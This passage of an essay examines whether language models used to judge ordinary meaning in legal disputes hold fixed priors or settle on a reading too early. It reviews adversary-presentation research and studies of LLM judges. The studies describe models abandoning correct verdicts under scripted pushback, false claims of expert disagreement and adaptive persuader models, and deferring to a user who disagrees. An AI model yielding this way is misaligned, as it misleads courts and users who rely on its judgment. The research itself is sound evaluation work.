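| 6 leading models and 5 small ones | Better of two responses | 0.19 | 3.8 |
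| 9 models (2024–25) | How sentences relate | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| 10 people | How sentences relate | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |

The figures for people partly reflect the method. For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100, much as a judge might open ten chats with one model. Ten people's answers help more than ten answers from one model because people's answers vary more. A model that reproduced the human split on every question would do as well as the ten people when asked ten times. People's labels also set the answer key, so there could be no question on which most people were wrong, whereas all nine models were wrong on 51. That standard is fair for ordinary meaning, since the judge wants to find the dominant reading.

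Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number, but it doesn't always make the panel more accurate. On Hossain and colleagues' main test, the mixed panel of eleven voted correctly 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

A judge could learn more from such a panel by looking for dissent than by counting votes. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the models are right, though much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be, and disagreement is a reason to look for a second reading of the text. Ten copies of one model would seldom disagree if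 their default was strong, so a judge using them would seldom get that warning.

Disagreement between courts is a similar warning that a phrase may be unclear, as it was with "physically restrained". If each appeals court had started from the same model's definition, some might still have rejected it after argument, but a split would have been less likely, and the phrase might have seemed clear.

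## Premature closure in human judges and the case for hearing both sides

A standard safeguard in American courts against judges making up their minds too soon is adversary presentation, in which an advocate for each side argues its case before a neutral judge decides. The classic defence of this procedure as a cure for premature closure is a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibility by Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and the lawyer John Randall. They wrote it for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools.

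### Fuller and Randall's argument

A judge who hears a dispute without lawyers must question the witnesses, and can't tell which testimony is relevant without some idea of what the case is about. In a passage quoted in Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), Fuller and Randall write that a familiar pattern soon seems to emerge and that "an accustomed label is waiting for the case". The judge applies the label without waiting for the rest of the evidence. Fuller and Randall attribute this to a sensible attempt to bring order to the hearing with a tentative theory, rather than to laziness or prejudice.

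The early theory "makes a strong imprint on the mind", and the harm comes when the judge then pays less attention to whatever contradicts it. A judge could hear every witness and still end up with the answer that seemed right after the first hour. Early labelling needn't lead to this neglect. A first diagnosis does little damage if the doctor drops it when the tests come back negative.

Fuller and Randall's remedy is to have two lawyers argue for opposite interpretations, which gives the judge a reason to put off classifying the case and time to examine its details. Each lawyer also develops one side as fully as possible. A judge working alone would have to argue wholeheartedly for each party in turn and then distrust both sets of arguments. Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, treats the lawyers' incentive to search as a separate argument from Fuller's point about the judge's mind.

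Fuller and Randall were writing about evidence, but their argument also applies to the meaning of words. Suppose a judge from outside the South reads a contract for "toboggans" between two Tennessee clothing shops and pictures sleds. References to sizes and wool might then seem odd to the judge. The lawyer for the shop that wanted knitted caps has a strong incentive to point them out and to find out how people in Tennessee use the word.

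Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), first circulated in 1957, a year before the report, gives a second reason for hearing argument, in addition to accuracy. Fuller defines adjudication by the parties' guaranteed opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair must also be impartial, but can choose by looking at the animals, without hearing from their owners. Unlike a voter who sleeps through a political broadcast, a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments has failed at the job. On this view, a judge who decides early and stops listening wrongs the losing party even if the decision is correct.

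### The tavern fight experiment

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested the argument in 1972. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) describes their design and criticises it in detail. Panels of college students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight, deciding whether a man who had met an assault with force had acted in lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had and half that he hadn't. They first led half of the students to expect that he was guilty.

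In the adversary version, two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements for one side. In the other version, one person read out all fifty, still grouped by side. Among students with no prior expectation, the number of readers made no significant difference to the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more found the man guilty when one person read everything. The difference was largest when they had so far heard only the incriminating facts.

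Both versions contained the same facts, so the adversary version can't have worked by giving the students more information. Perhaps people who hear facts from a table marked "prosecution" expect a reply and wait for it. That would support the part of the argument about delay. The experiment couldn't test the part about effort, because neither reader had to find anything.

Damaska raises several objections. The students took the statements as true, so their task was closer to hearing closing arguments than to weighing evidence. The case had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. The judge only listened in both versions, whereas judges in continental Europe question the witnesses themselves. And with 25 facts on each side, a slight leaning could easily decide the result. Damaska suspects that the difference might have disappeared if the students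 had needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Peter Brett published another critique, *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973). Freedman, who supports the adversary system, concedes that the criticisms by Brett and Damaska "destroy the usefulness of the study". That concession goes too far for disputes about meaning. Damaska accepted the result but described it more narrowly, as showing that in close cases two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does. Disputes over ordinary meaning, such as the one about Snell's trampoline, are often close cases with established facts.

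The experiment has another weakness as a test of premature closure. The researchers created the students' expectation beforehand, so it did not form while they listened. The result is therefore evidence that hearing two advocates can weaken a leaning a judge brings to the case. That is closer to the problem of a fixed prior than to the one Fuller and Randall described, though an expectation created for an experiment may be much easier to shift than one a person has held for years.

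### What partisan lawyers add

A year later, the same researchers tested partisan effort in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The students traded points for facts, with each new fact requiring more points, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half the students to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision. They also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found were favourable.

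When only a quarter of the facts helped the client, partisan lawyers bought about 25 to 28 facts on average, compared with 19 to 22 for neutral lawyers. Otherwise the two groups bought similar numbers. Partisan lawyers therefore investigated more when their case was weak, and a judge with an early theory is most likely to neglect the weak side.

The researchers then combined the lawyers into pairs to see which facts would reach the judge. The table gives the percentage of facts favouring one party. In the last row, that party has the partisan lawyer.

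| Lawyers | 25% of facts found | 50% of facts found | 75% of facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 25% presented | 50% presented | 75% presented |
| Both partisan | 36% presented | 50% presented | 64% presented |
| One partisan, one neutral | 33% presented | 60% presented | 88% presented |

Two partisan lawyers made an uneven case look more even without giving the judge more information overall. Every type of lawyer pair presented about 18 to 20 different facts.

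Freedman reads more into the study than it can support. He reports that neutral investigators stop searching once they feel confident, which would be premature closure. Lind and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation of their results, but they did not measure when anyone became confident. Freedman also thinks that having a partisan opponent makes lawyers more candid, because those who had one passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own clients. Lind and colleagues suggest instead that these lawyers may have wanted to win so much that they mistook unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Those who overestimated the strength of their case did tend to pass on more of the harmful facts.

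Later work supports the idea that taking a side changes how people see a case. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an adversarial role distorts people's interpretation of the evidence, beliefs and judgments. Spamann (2024) describes two such experiments. In one, by Simon and others, people investigated a university disciplinary case on behalf of one side. In the other, by Engel and Glöckner, people sketched the pleadings in a criminal case as an intern for the prosecution or the defence. A lawyer who comes to believe in the client's reading may look harder for support, but becomes a less reliable judge of how strong that reading is.

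### When a reading seems obvious

A judge may label a legal text "clear" too early. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) found that people interpreting contracts overestimate how many others share their reading, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. A judge among the 17 per cent who thought Belinda's policy covered her leaking paint might well assume that most readers would agree, and so see no reason to look for a second reading.

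Policy preferences can also affect whether a text seems clear, as Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani found when they asked nearly 1,000 law students whether statutes were ambiguous. But when they asked whether ordinary readers would agree on a statute's meaning, the students' answers were no longer linked to their policy preferences.

Judges could therefore guard against their own preferences by asking how ordinary readers would understand the text. But this requires them to estimate how other people read it, and false consensus distorts that estimate. Even a judge who is indifferent to the outcome could be much too sure that everyone else reads the clause the same way.

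In routine contract cases, false consensus is probably a greater danger than political bias. Earlier studies had found political bias in how law clerks and students perceived legal arguments, but Spamann points out that lawyers may not show it in disputes where they have no stake and no prior view. Few judges have strong feelings about whether a navigation unit is a car accessory, but judges can still overestimate how many people share their answer.

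*One-sided Evidence* (Brenner et al.) suggests why hearing one side may make people overconfident. Each party tells a coherent story, and the two stories conflict, so someone who has heard only one has less reason to doubt it. An opposing lawyer can make the judge aware of another reading, but the lawyer's argument is much weaker evidence of how many people hold that reading, since an advocate would also defend an unusual one if the client needed it.

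### The costs of relying on advocates

Advocates can distort a case as well as complete it. In the 1973 experiment, evidence that ran three to one against a party looked less than two to one after lawyers for both sides chose what to present. Lind and colleagues see this as a benefit if the facts the lawyers first found were unrepresentative. If those facts were representative, though, the judge never learns how strong the better case is. Nobody in the experiment decided the case, so it can't show whether a judge would allow for the lawyers' selection.

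Damaska lists other drawbacks. Lawyers who prepare witnesses can alter their memories, and cross-examination can make an honest witness look unreliable. Neither matters much when the dispute is about the words of a contract. A more relevant drawback is that the parties may leave out whatever helps neither of them. If the policyholder argues for a very broad reading of a clause and the insurer for a very narrow one, the judge may never hear the reading most people would give.

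Brett preferred a judge who can look for material that neither party wants to present. Freedman replies that such a judge is equally free to ignore every line of inquiry except the one that first looked promising. He adds that American courts can hear more than two sides, for example when outside groups file their own briefs. These replies are reasonable, but an outside brief is far more likely in a major statutory case than in a dispute over one family's insurance.

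Fuller recognised a related limit in problems he called "polycentric", where changing one part shifts all the others. Dividing a collection of paintings between two museums is an example, because what each museum wants depends on what else it gets. He thought nearly every court case was polycentric to some degree. When an appeals court interprets "physically restrained" in Joseph Deleon's case, the decision also affects later defendants whose lawyers the court hasn't heard. He therefore thought courts should be willing to reformulate a precedent when later cases reveal a problem.

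Unequal resources are a more serious objection in practice. The argument for hearing both sides assumes two capable advocates, yet Freedman notes that Americans have no general right to a lawyer at public expense in civil cases, which include most disputes over contracts and insurance. In the last row of the table, where the facts were evenly balanced and only one party had a partisan lawyer, 60 per cent of what reached the judge favoured that party. The other lawyer was neutral but just as able to buy facts, so a party with no lawyer would presumably do worse.

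A judge may also discount both sides, on the assumption that lawyers will argue anything. As a simplification, the judge's final view can be written as

L + w(A − B)

where L is the judge's first leaning, A and B are the strengths of the two sides' arguments, and w is the weight the judge gives to argument. If w is close to zero, the judge sits through the whole hearing and ends up at L. The same happens to an attentive judge if the arguments are equally strong. In the tavern experiment the facts were balanced, so this sum would predict the same verdicts however many people read them out. The verdicts differed, which suggests that hearing two advocates weakened L itself.

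### What the argument assumes about the judge

Fuller and Randall's judge starts with an open mind and forms a leaning during the hearing. Delaying judgment can prevent that leaning, but not one the judge already has. Damaska cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that judges used to seeing criminals tend to be prejudiced against the accused from the start. In continental Europe, judges commonly read a file on the case before trial. Damaska compares them to scientists, who can form a hypothesis and still test it fairly. Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Yugoslavia, disagreed. Freedman quotes his view that someone who begins with only a police report and the prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial".

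The safeguards around a single judge also depend on judges having different leanings. A colleague on the panel or a judge on appeal can catch a hasty label only if they see the case differently.

Finally, the leaning has to yield to argument, and more to good arguments than to bad ones. Advocacy is wasted if no argument can move the judge, but if any argument can, the decision goes to whichever side can afford the better lawyer. The 1972 experiment is some evidence that people's leanings do yield, but whether a language model's default does has to be tested on models.

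## Whether opposing arguments move a model off its default

A lawyer who wants a court to read "toboggan" as a cap has to overcome the judge's first thought of a sled. If the court consults a language model, the lawyer also has to overcome the model's default. How hard that is depends on whether the default comes from premature closure or from a prior fixed by training, because argument should affect the two differently.

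### What each explanation predicts

Premature closure happens while the judge is still hearing the case, so the party that speaks first should have an advantage. Swapping the order of the speakers should change some decisions, and the advantage should shrink if the judge waits until both have finished before reaching a conclusion. Fuller and Randall's argument for having two advocates depends on the judge waiting.

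A language model could behave this way because it processes a prompt from left to right. The first brief can therefore affect how the model represents the second, but not the reverse.

Swapping the speakers or delaying the decision should not change a prior fixed in training, because the model has it before it reads either brief. A chat doesn't change the model's weights, so a lawyer who argues a model out of its default in one chat will face the same default in the next. The prior could also affect the briefs if one model writes both, since the brief for its default reading may be better because its training data included more material on that side.

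Agreement between copies doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct, because a hundred copies that receive the same briefs in the same order could all settle too early on the same side. Testing the explanations requires changing what the copies receive.

Both explanations could be true of the same model. The apparent default might also be an effect of the question's form, as when a model picks option A regardless of what it says.

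| Explanation | Swap the briefs | Delay the decision | Swap the answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | First speaker's advantage moves | Advantage shrinks | No effect |
| Training-fixed prior | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Form of the question | No effect | No effect | Reading reverses |

### A prior of 9 to 1

A probability of 90 per cent is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, gives

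final odds = prior odds × strength of the arguments

The strength is the factor by which the arguments should change the odds. If the policyholder's argument favours coverage by a factor of 4 and the insurer's opposes it by a factor of 4, they cancel and their combined strength is 1. (In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, which gives the earlier sum L + w(A − B) with w equal to 1.)

Suppose every copy of a model starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of coverage. After evenly matched arguments, they are all still at 9 to 1. Five human judges might start at 9 to 1, 3 to 1, even, 1 to 3 and 1 to 9. After the same arguments, two would favour the policyholder, two would favour the insurer, and one would be undecided.

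If the insurer has the better argument by a factor of 4, the first human judge's odds fall to 2.25 to 1, which still favours coverage, but the other four judges favour the insurer. The odds for every copy of the model also fall to 2.25 to 1, so the insurer loses before all of them if each gives its more probable reading. An advantage of 10 would persuade every copy. Because the copies share a prior, a fairly good argument that would succeed before some human judges, whose priors vary, fails in every court that relies on the model.

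A group of different models may split more like the human judges. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 models each played 12 jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. On average, the most common charge received 64.5 per cent of the predictions, and the predictions were unanimous in only three cases. Some of this disagreement comes from the juror profiles and from including the defendant's statement in only some runs, so these figures don't measure how much the models' own priors differ.

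Premature closure also makes the order of the arguments matter. Suppose each side's argument multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, but the judge gives the second argument only half weight, so it multiplies them by 3, the square root of 9. A judge who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 1 for whoever spoke first. A judge who starts at 9 to 1 for coverage ends at 27 to 1 if the policyholder speaks first and 3 to 1 if the insurer does. The verdict is "covered" in both of these cases, so a test that recorded only verdicts would miss the order effect.

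Both problems would be visible in the odds. Multiplying 27 by 3 and taking the square root gives the prior of 9, and the gap between 27 and 3 measures the effect of order. This works only if the arguments are equally strong and the order effect is the same size in both directions.

### Challenges after the first answer

Most experiments don't present two advocates. They let a model answer and then argue against the answer.

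Coan and Surden (2025), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked Claude 3 Opus and a GPT-4 model, both from 2024, to decide two US Supreme Court disputes, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. When given no instructions on method, both models followed the precedents in force in June 2022. They reached the same results when told to decide as a liberal, but reversed them when given a short instruction to follow the Constitution's original public meaning.

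Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments to each answer and told them to rewrite the decision. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight combinations of question and method. In *Simulating AI Constitutional Interpretation*, Surden (2024) says any first-year law student could come up with these counterarguments.

The article calls this a simple illustration and does not establish what caused the reversals. The content of the arguments may have caused them, or the phrase "rewrite your decision" may have signaled that the user wanted a different decision. Asking for a rewrite without giving any arguments would have been a useful control.

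In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) compared arguing against a model's choice with simply asking it to reconsider. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, chose the better of two chatbot responses in 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 choices, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the rejected response changed 49 per cent. The most effective challenge was a claim that outside experts disagreed, which changed 74 per cent of choices, more than giving reasons did.

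Newer models also change their verdicts when challenged. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Repeating the question, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2 to 9 per cent of a model's verdicts on average. Scripted pushback, repeated for up to ten turns, changed 25 to 71 per cent. A second model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62 to 91 per cent.

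Those last two ranges seem to be ranges across tasks rather than across models. For the adaptive persuader, 62 and 91 per cent match the lowest and highest task averages over all nine judges. For the script that falsely claims three independent reviewers disagreed, 25 and 71 per cent match the lowest and highest task averages, but only among tasks with a two-way verdict. When the judges used a five-point scale, the lowest average was 19 per cent. Among individual models, Grok 4.1 Reasoning kept 81 per cent of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42 per cent, averaged over all tasks and kinds of pressure.

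The three models that ran with reasoning switched on kept the most verdicts, 79 to 81 per cent, while the other six kept 42 to 70 per cent. Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept 65 per cent. The GPT and Claude models ran without reasoning, so a court may find the same models harder to persuade in their reasoning modes. The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the tasks, the share of verdicts that scripted pushback changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader was as effective as it was on the borderline items.

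### Separating the prior from the commitment

A model may stick to its first answer because its weights favor that answer or because the answer is visible in its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these causes. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx", and added advice from a fictitious second model whose accuracy they stated. The weights were the same in both conditions, so only the visibility of the first answer could explain a difference between them.

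Gemma 3 12B, a small 2025 model from Google, changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When given opposing advice, it changed 39.2 per cent of visible answers and 85.0 per cent of hidden ones. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

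This resembles the way a model's earlier words can commit it to a conclusion. Simple copying doesn't explain it. In a further test, the researchers asked the model to pick the even one of two numbers, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8 per cent of the time.

With its answer hidden, the model gave opposing advice far too much weight. If it is 90 per cent sure and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the rule gives

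9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7

or about 3.9 to 1, which is 79 per cent. It should keep its answer. In fact, with 70 per cent advice, Gemma switched more often than not unless it had started out about 96 per cent sure. When the prompt described the adviser as right half the time, no better than a coin, the model still tended to switch if it had been less than 77 per cent sure. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

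A leaning in a model's weights is therefore not necessarily hard to shift. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model yielded to information that contradicted what its weights contain, although they note that one might have expected it to resist. But their study tested city latitudes, which are matters of fact, and gave the model advice without reasons. A model might respond differently to an argument about the meaning of "landscaping".

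### Yielding is not weighing

A judge who weighs arguments moves further for a good argument than for a bad one, and towards the side it supports. A model that yields to any objection also leaves its default, but it adopts the last speaker's position regardless of how good the argument is or which side it supports. In terms of odds, weighing an argument multiplies the prior odds by a factor that depends on the argument, whereas yielding discards the prior odds.

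In Coan and Surden's study, the models reversed their position on abortion rights when given opposing arguments, whether they had started in favour or against. Either side would therefore have won by arguing last.

Dutta and Moharir tested the direction of movement more carefully in a second version of their experiment. They chose which response to argue for regardless of the model's first answer, so the challenge sometimes supported that answer. The models changed 19.4 per cent of their answers, but gave the response the challenge favoured slightly less often than after a neutral request (49.4 against 51.3 per cent). Since the neutral request changed no answers, about 9 per cent of answers must have moved towards the favoured response and about 11 per cent away from it. The models were about as likely to drop an answer when the challenge supported it as when it opposed it. They may have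 treated any further message on the subject as evidence that their answer was wrong.

In the first version, the models abandoned 54 per cent of the choices that human raters disagreed with and 45 per cent of those they agreed with. A reversal therefore multiplied the odds of an initial error by only 1.2 (54/45). When a model changes its reading under challenge, a court learns very little about whether the first reading was mistaken.

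Both studies also report that most changes made things worse. In Dutta and Moharir's test, 64 per cent of the changes that could be scored moved away from the human preference. In *Jagged Judges*, 56 to 63 per cent of changes under scripted pushback moved away from the correct label, and 70 per cent did so with the adaptive persuader. These figures should be compared with the models' initial accuracy. If a model is right 68 per cent of the time and flips its answers at random, 68 per cent of the flips will be harmful. The pressure did lower accuracy, but if the models' initial accuracy was above 56 to 63 per cent, the results under scripted pushback could mean that they were slightly more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

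How easily a verdict changes may still be useful evidence that a question is open. *Jagged Judges* found that the items on which its nine models initially disagreed were also the easiest to flip, with an average rank correlation of about 0.6. Dutta and Moharir found that 75 per cent of choices flipped where their two models had initially disagreed, compared with 43 per cent where they had agreed. When a court must decide whether a clause is ambiguous, a reading that changes at the first objection is worth noticing, though the 43 per cent rate where models agreed means many false alarms.

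### Two advocates before a model judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports the closest experiment to adversary presentation. It used 15 appeals in which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge. Each received the facts, the legal issue and two opposing arguments by different models, and chose a winner.

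Because these cases have no agreed answer, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the advocate's identity mattered. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so if arguments made no difference, each would win half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

This measure runs from 0, when the two win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to 91 per cent of contests, depending on the judge.

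A low score can mean that the judge has a firm default or that it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis ran three further tests. They asked the judge for a decision with no arguments, gave it only GPT-5.1's argument against that decision, and swapped the order of the two sides. The table shows six of the twenty set-ups.

| Judge (2025–26) | Best advocate beats worst | Gives its usual answer with no arguments | Changes after one-sided argument | Changes when order is swapped |
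|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 67% | 92% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 73% | 97% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 93% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87% | 88% | 74% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 88% | 75% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 72% | 82% | 58% |

(The first Gemini figure is for Gemini 3 Pro. Google withdrew it before the later tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

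Of the six models, GPT-5 nano was least affected by the quality of the advocate (first column), because it yielded to almost any argument and weighed very little. It gave way to a one-sided argument 82 per cent of the time, and swapping the sides changed its decision more often than if it had decided at random. Gemini has a similar score in the first column, but because it hardly moved when only one side argued.

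The largest models behave much as if they had a strong prior. Each large set-up from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whichever models wrote the arguments. But the prompts included the facts, so a judge who had found the better answer would also favour one party regardless of who wrote the arguments. The party these models favoured had won in court only 36 to 55 per cent of the time, but this doesn't settle the matter because the courts were divided.

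Suttle and Lillis also tried the one-sided argument as a reply in a chat, after the model had given its first decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when it saw the same kind of argument without the earlier exchange. The difference looks like deference to a user who disagreed. GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17 to 11 per cent, which is closer to Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models tend to keep their visible answers. A court that argues with a chatbot after it has answered may therefore be measuring the chatbot's deference to the user. Putting both briefs in the first prompt avoids this, because there is no single user's opinion to defer to.

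The judges did respond to some legal content. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 argued against itself and only one side had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight match-ups. The advantage was small each time, but the probability of all eight favoring that side by chance is 1 in 256.

### What order effects show

Swapping the order of the two sides' arguments changed 11 to 58 per cent of decisions across the twenty judges. Suttle and Lillis conclude that this goes beyond ordinary inconsistency because, in almost every set-up, a judge shown no arguments gave its less common answer less often than the swap changed its decisions. But this comparison can understate chance differences, because a swap compares two runs and either could give the less common answer. A judge that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time will give different answers in 8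 to 15 per cent of pairs of runs, depending on how the variation is spread across cases, so Gemini's 11 per cent could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 should give different answers in only 3 to 6 per cent of pairs, so its 18 per cent is probably a real effect of order.

Premature closure should favour the first speaker, so not every order effect is evidence of it. In the paper's table, seven set-ups (eight according to its text) lean significantly towards one position, and five of the seven favour the party that spoke second. The judges in those five gave the later argument too much weight or the earlier one too little, and asking them to delay the decision would not obviously help.

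Order also affects stronger models less in other studies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two responses being compared changed 32 per cent of verdicts by the small Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15 per cent of those by MiniMax's stronger models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B to judge claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser raised accuracy when it was right but sharply lowered GPT-4o's when it was confidently wrong. Advice from two opposing debaters was safer, though their speaking order still mattered.

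*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) examined the internal activity of four model judges before they gave a verdict, and could predict from it which verdicts would change when the order was swapped. This is consistent with the model forming a leaning as it processes the material, but the activity might only mark the questions on which the model is unsure. The study doesn't show that the activity causes the flips.

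*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found behaviour closer to premature closure. It gave models claims on which the evidence conflicted and let them answer that the evidence conflicted, but some still judged the claim true or false. The study then checked the lists of evidence that the models had written themselves. The list included evidence against the verdict in 27 of 58 such cases for one open-weight model and 13 of 37 for another. Fuller and Randall's judge stops noticing contrary evidence. In those cases, the models had listed it and still gave a verdict without saying that the matter was open, so more time to read would not fix the problem.

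### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Suttle and Lillis's design could be adapted to ordinary meaning. A researcher might start with 60 disputed phrases such as "landscaping" and survey at least 100 people on each to find the dominant reading. The set should include some phrases where the model's default matches that reading and some where it doesn't. Otherwise, a model that keeps its default might simply be right.

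The next step is to measure the default by asking about each phrase in many fresh chats, with no arguments. Half the questions should be worded so that "yes" means the opposite reading, and the answer options should appear in both orders. If reversing the wording or the options also reverses the reading, the default comes from the question's format, and the phrase should go into a separate group. For the other phrases, the prior odds can be calculated from the share of chats that give each reading or, preferably, from the token probabilities.

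Two opposing briefs then go to the judge, with four things varied:

- **Order.** Each brief comes first in half the trials.
- **Timing.** The judge either decides once at the end or gives a provisional reading after the first brief.
- **Strength.** Each side has a strong brief and a weak one of similar length and style, with the best point removed. Lawyers who don't know which model wrote a brief rate its strength.
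- **Models.** Three companies' models act as judge, and the advocates run either on the judge's own model or on another.

Each phrase needs 96 trials to cover two orders, two timings, four combinations of strength, two sources of advocates and three judges. Sixty phrases with ten repetitions would take 57,600 verdicts, a little over twice as many as Suttle and Lillis collected in their main experiment.

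The results could be fitted to

log(final odds) = b log(prior odds) + w(A − B) + ks

The odds are always those of the default reading. A and B are the rated strengths of the briefs for and against that reading, and s is +1 if the supporting brief comes first and −1 if it comes second. The parameters to estimate are b, w and k.

A strong prior fixed by training would give a b near 1 and a k near zero. If b is near zero, the default disappears once the model has arguments to weigh, so it poses little risk to a court that hears both sides. Premature closure would give a positive k that grows when the judge has to commit after the first brief. A negative k would mean that the side arguing last has the advantage. Both b and k could be large in the same model. If w is close to zero, the judge isn't weighing the arguments at all, even if a one-sided brief shifts its answer a lot.

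Running the advocates on the judge's own model tests whether the model's default also affects the briefs. If lawyers who don't know the author find that the model writes better briefs for its default than against it, then hearing two advocates protects the other side less than it seems to. *Jagged Judges* has some data on models persuading themselves, but the results are hard to interpret. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70 per cent of its own verdicts and 47 per cent of other companies' models' verdicts, while Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19 per cent of its own and 36 per cent of the others'. Claude was generally easy to persuade and Grok was hard to persuade, which could explain both results without any special effect of sharing weights.

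Future studies should give people the same briefs as the models, because *Jagged Judges* lacks this human comparison. About 30 readers for each version of a dispute would show whether a model's b and k are unusual. It would be better still to use judges, if enough agreed to take part.

A last group of phrases should have definitions that contradict the usual sense of the word. A contract might state that "toboggan" means a knitted cap. Since the text settles the question, a model that still answers "sled" has a default strong enough to override what it has read. One advocate should also urge the judge to ignore the definition and follow common speech. A model that agrees fails in the opposite way, by letting an argument override the contract. A court would want a model that keeps to the definition whatever the advocates argue and, where there is no definition, gives up its default for a strong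 argument but not for a weak one.
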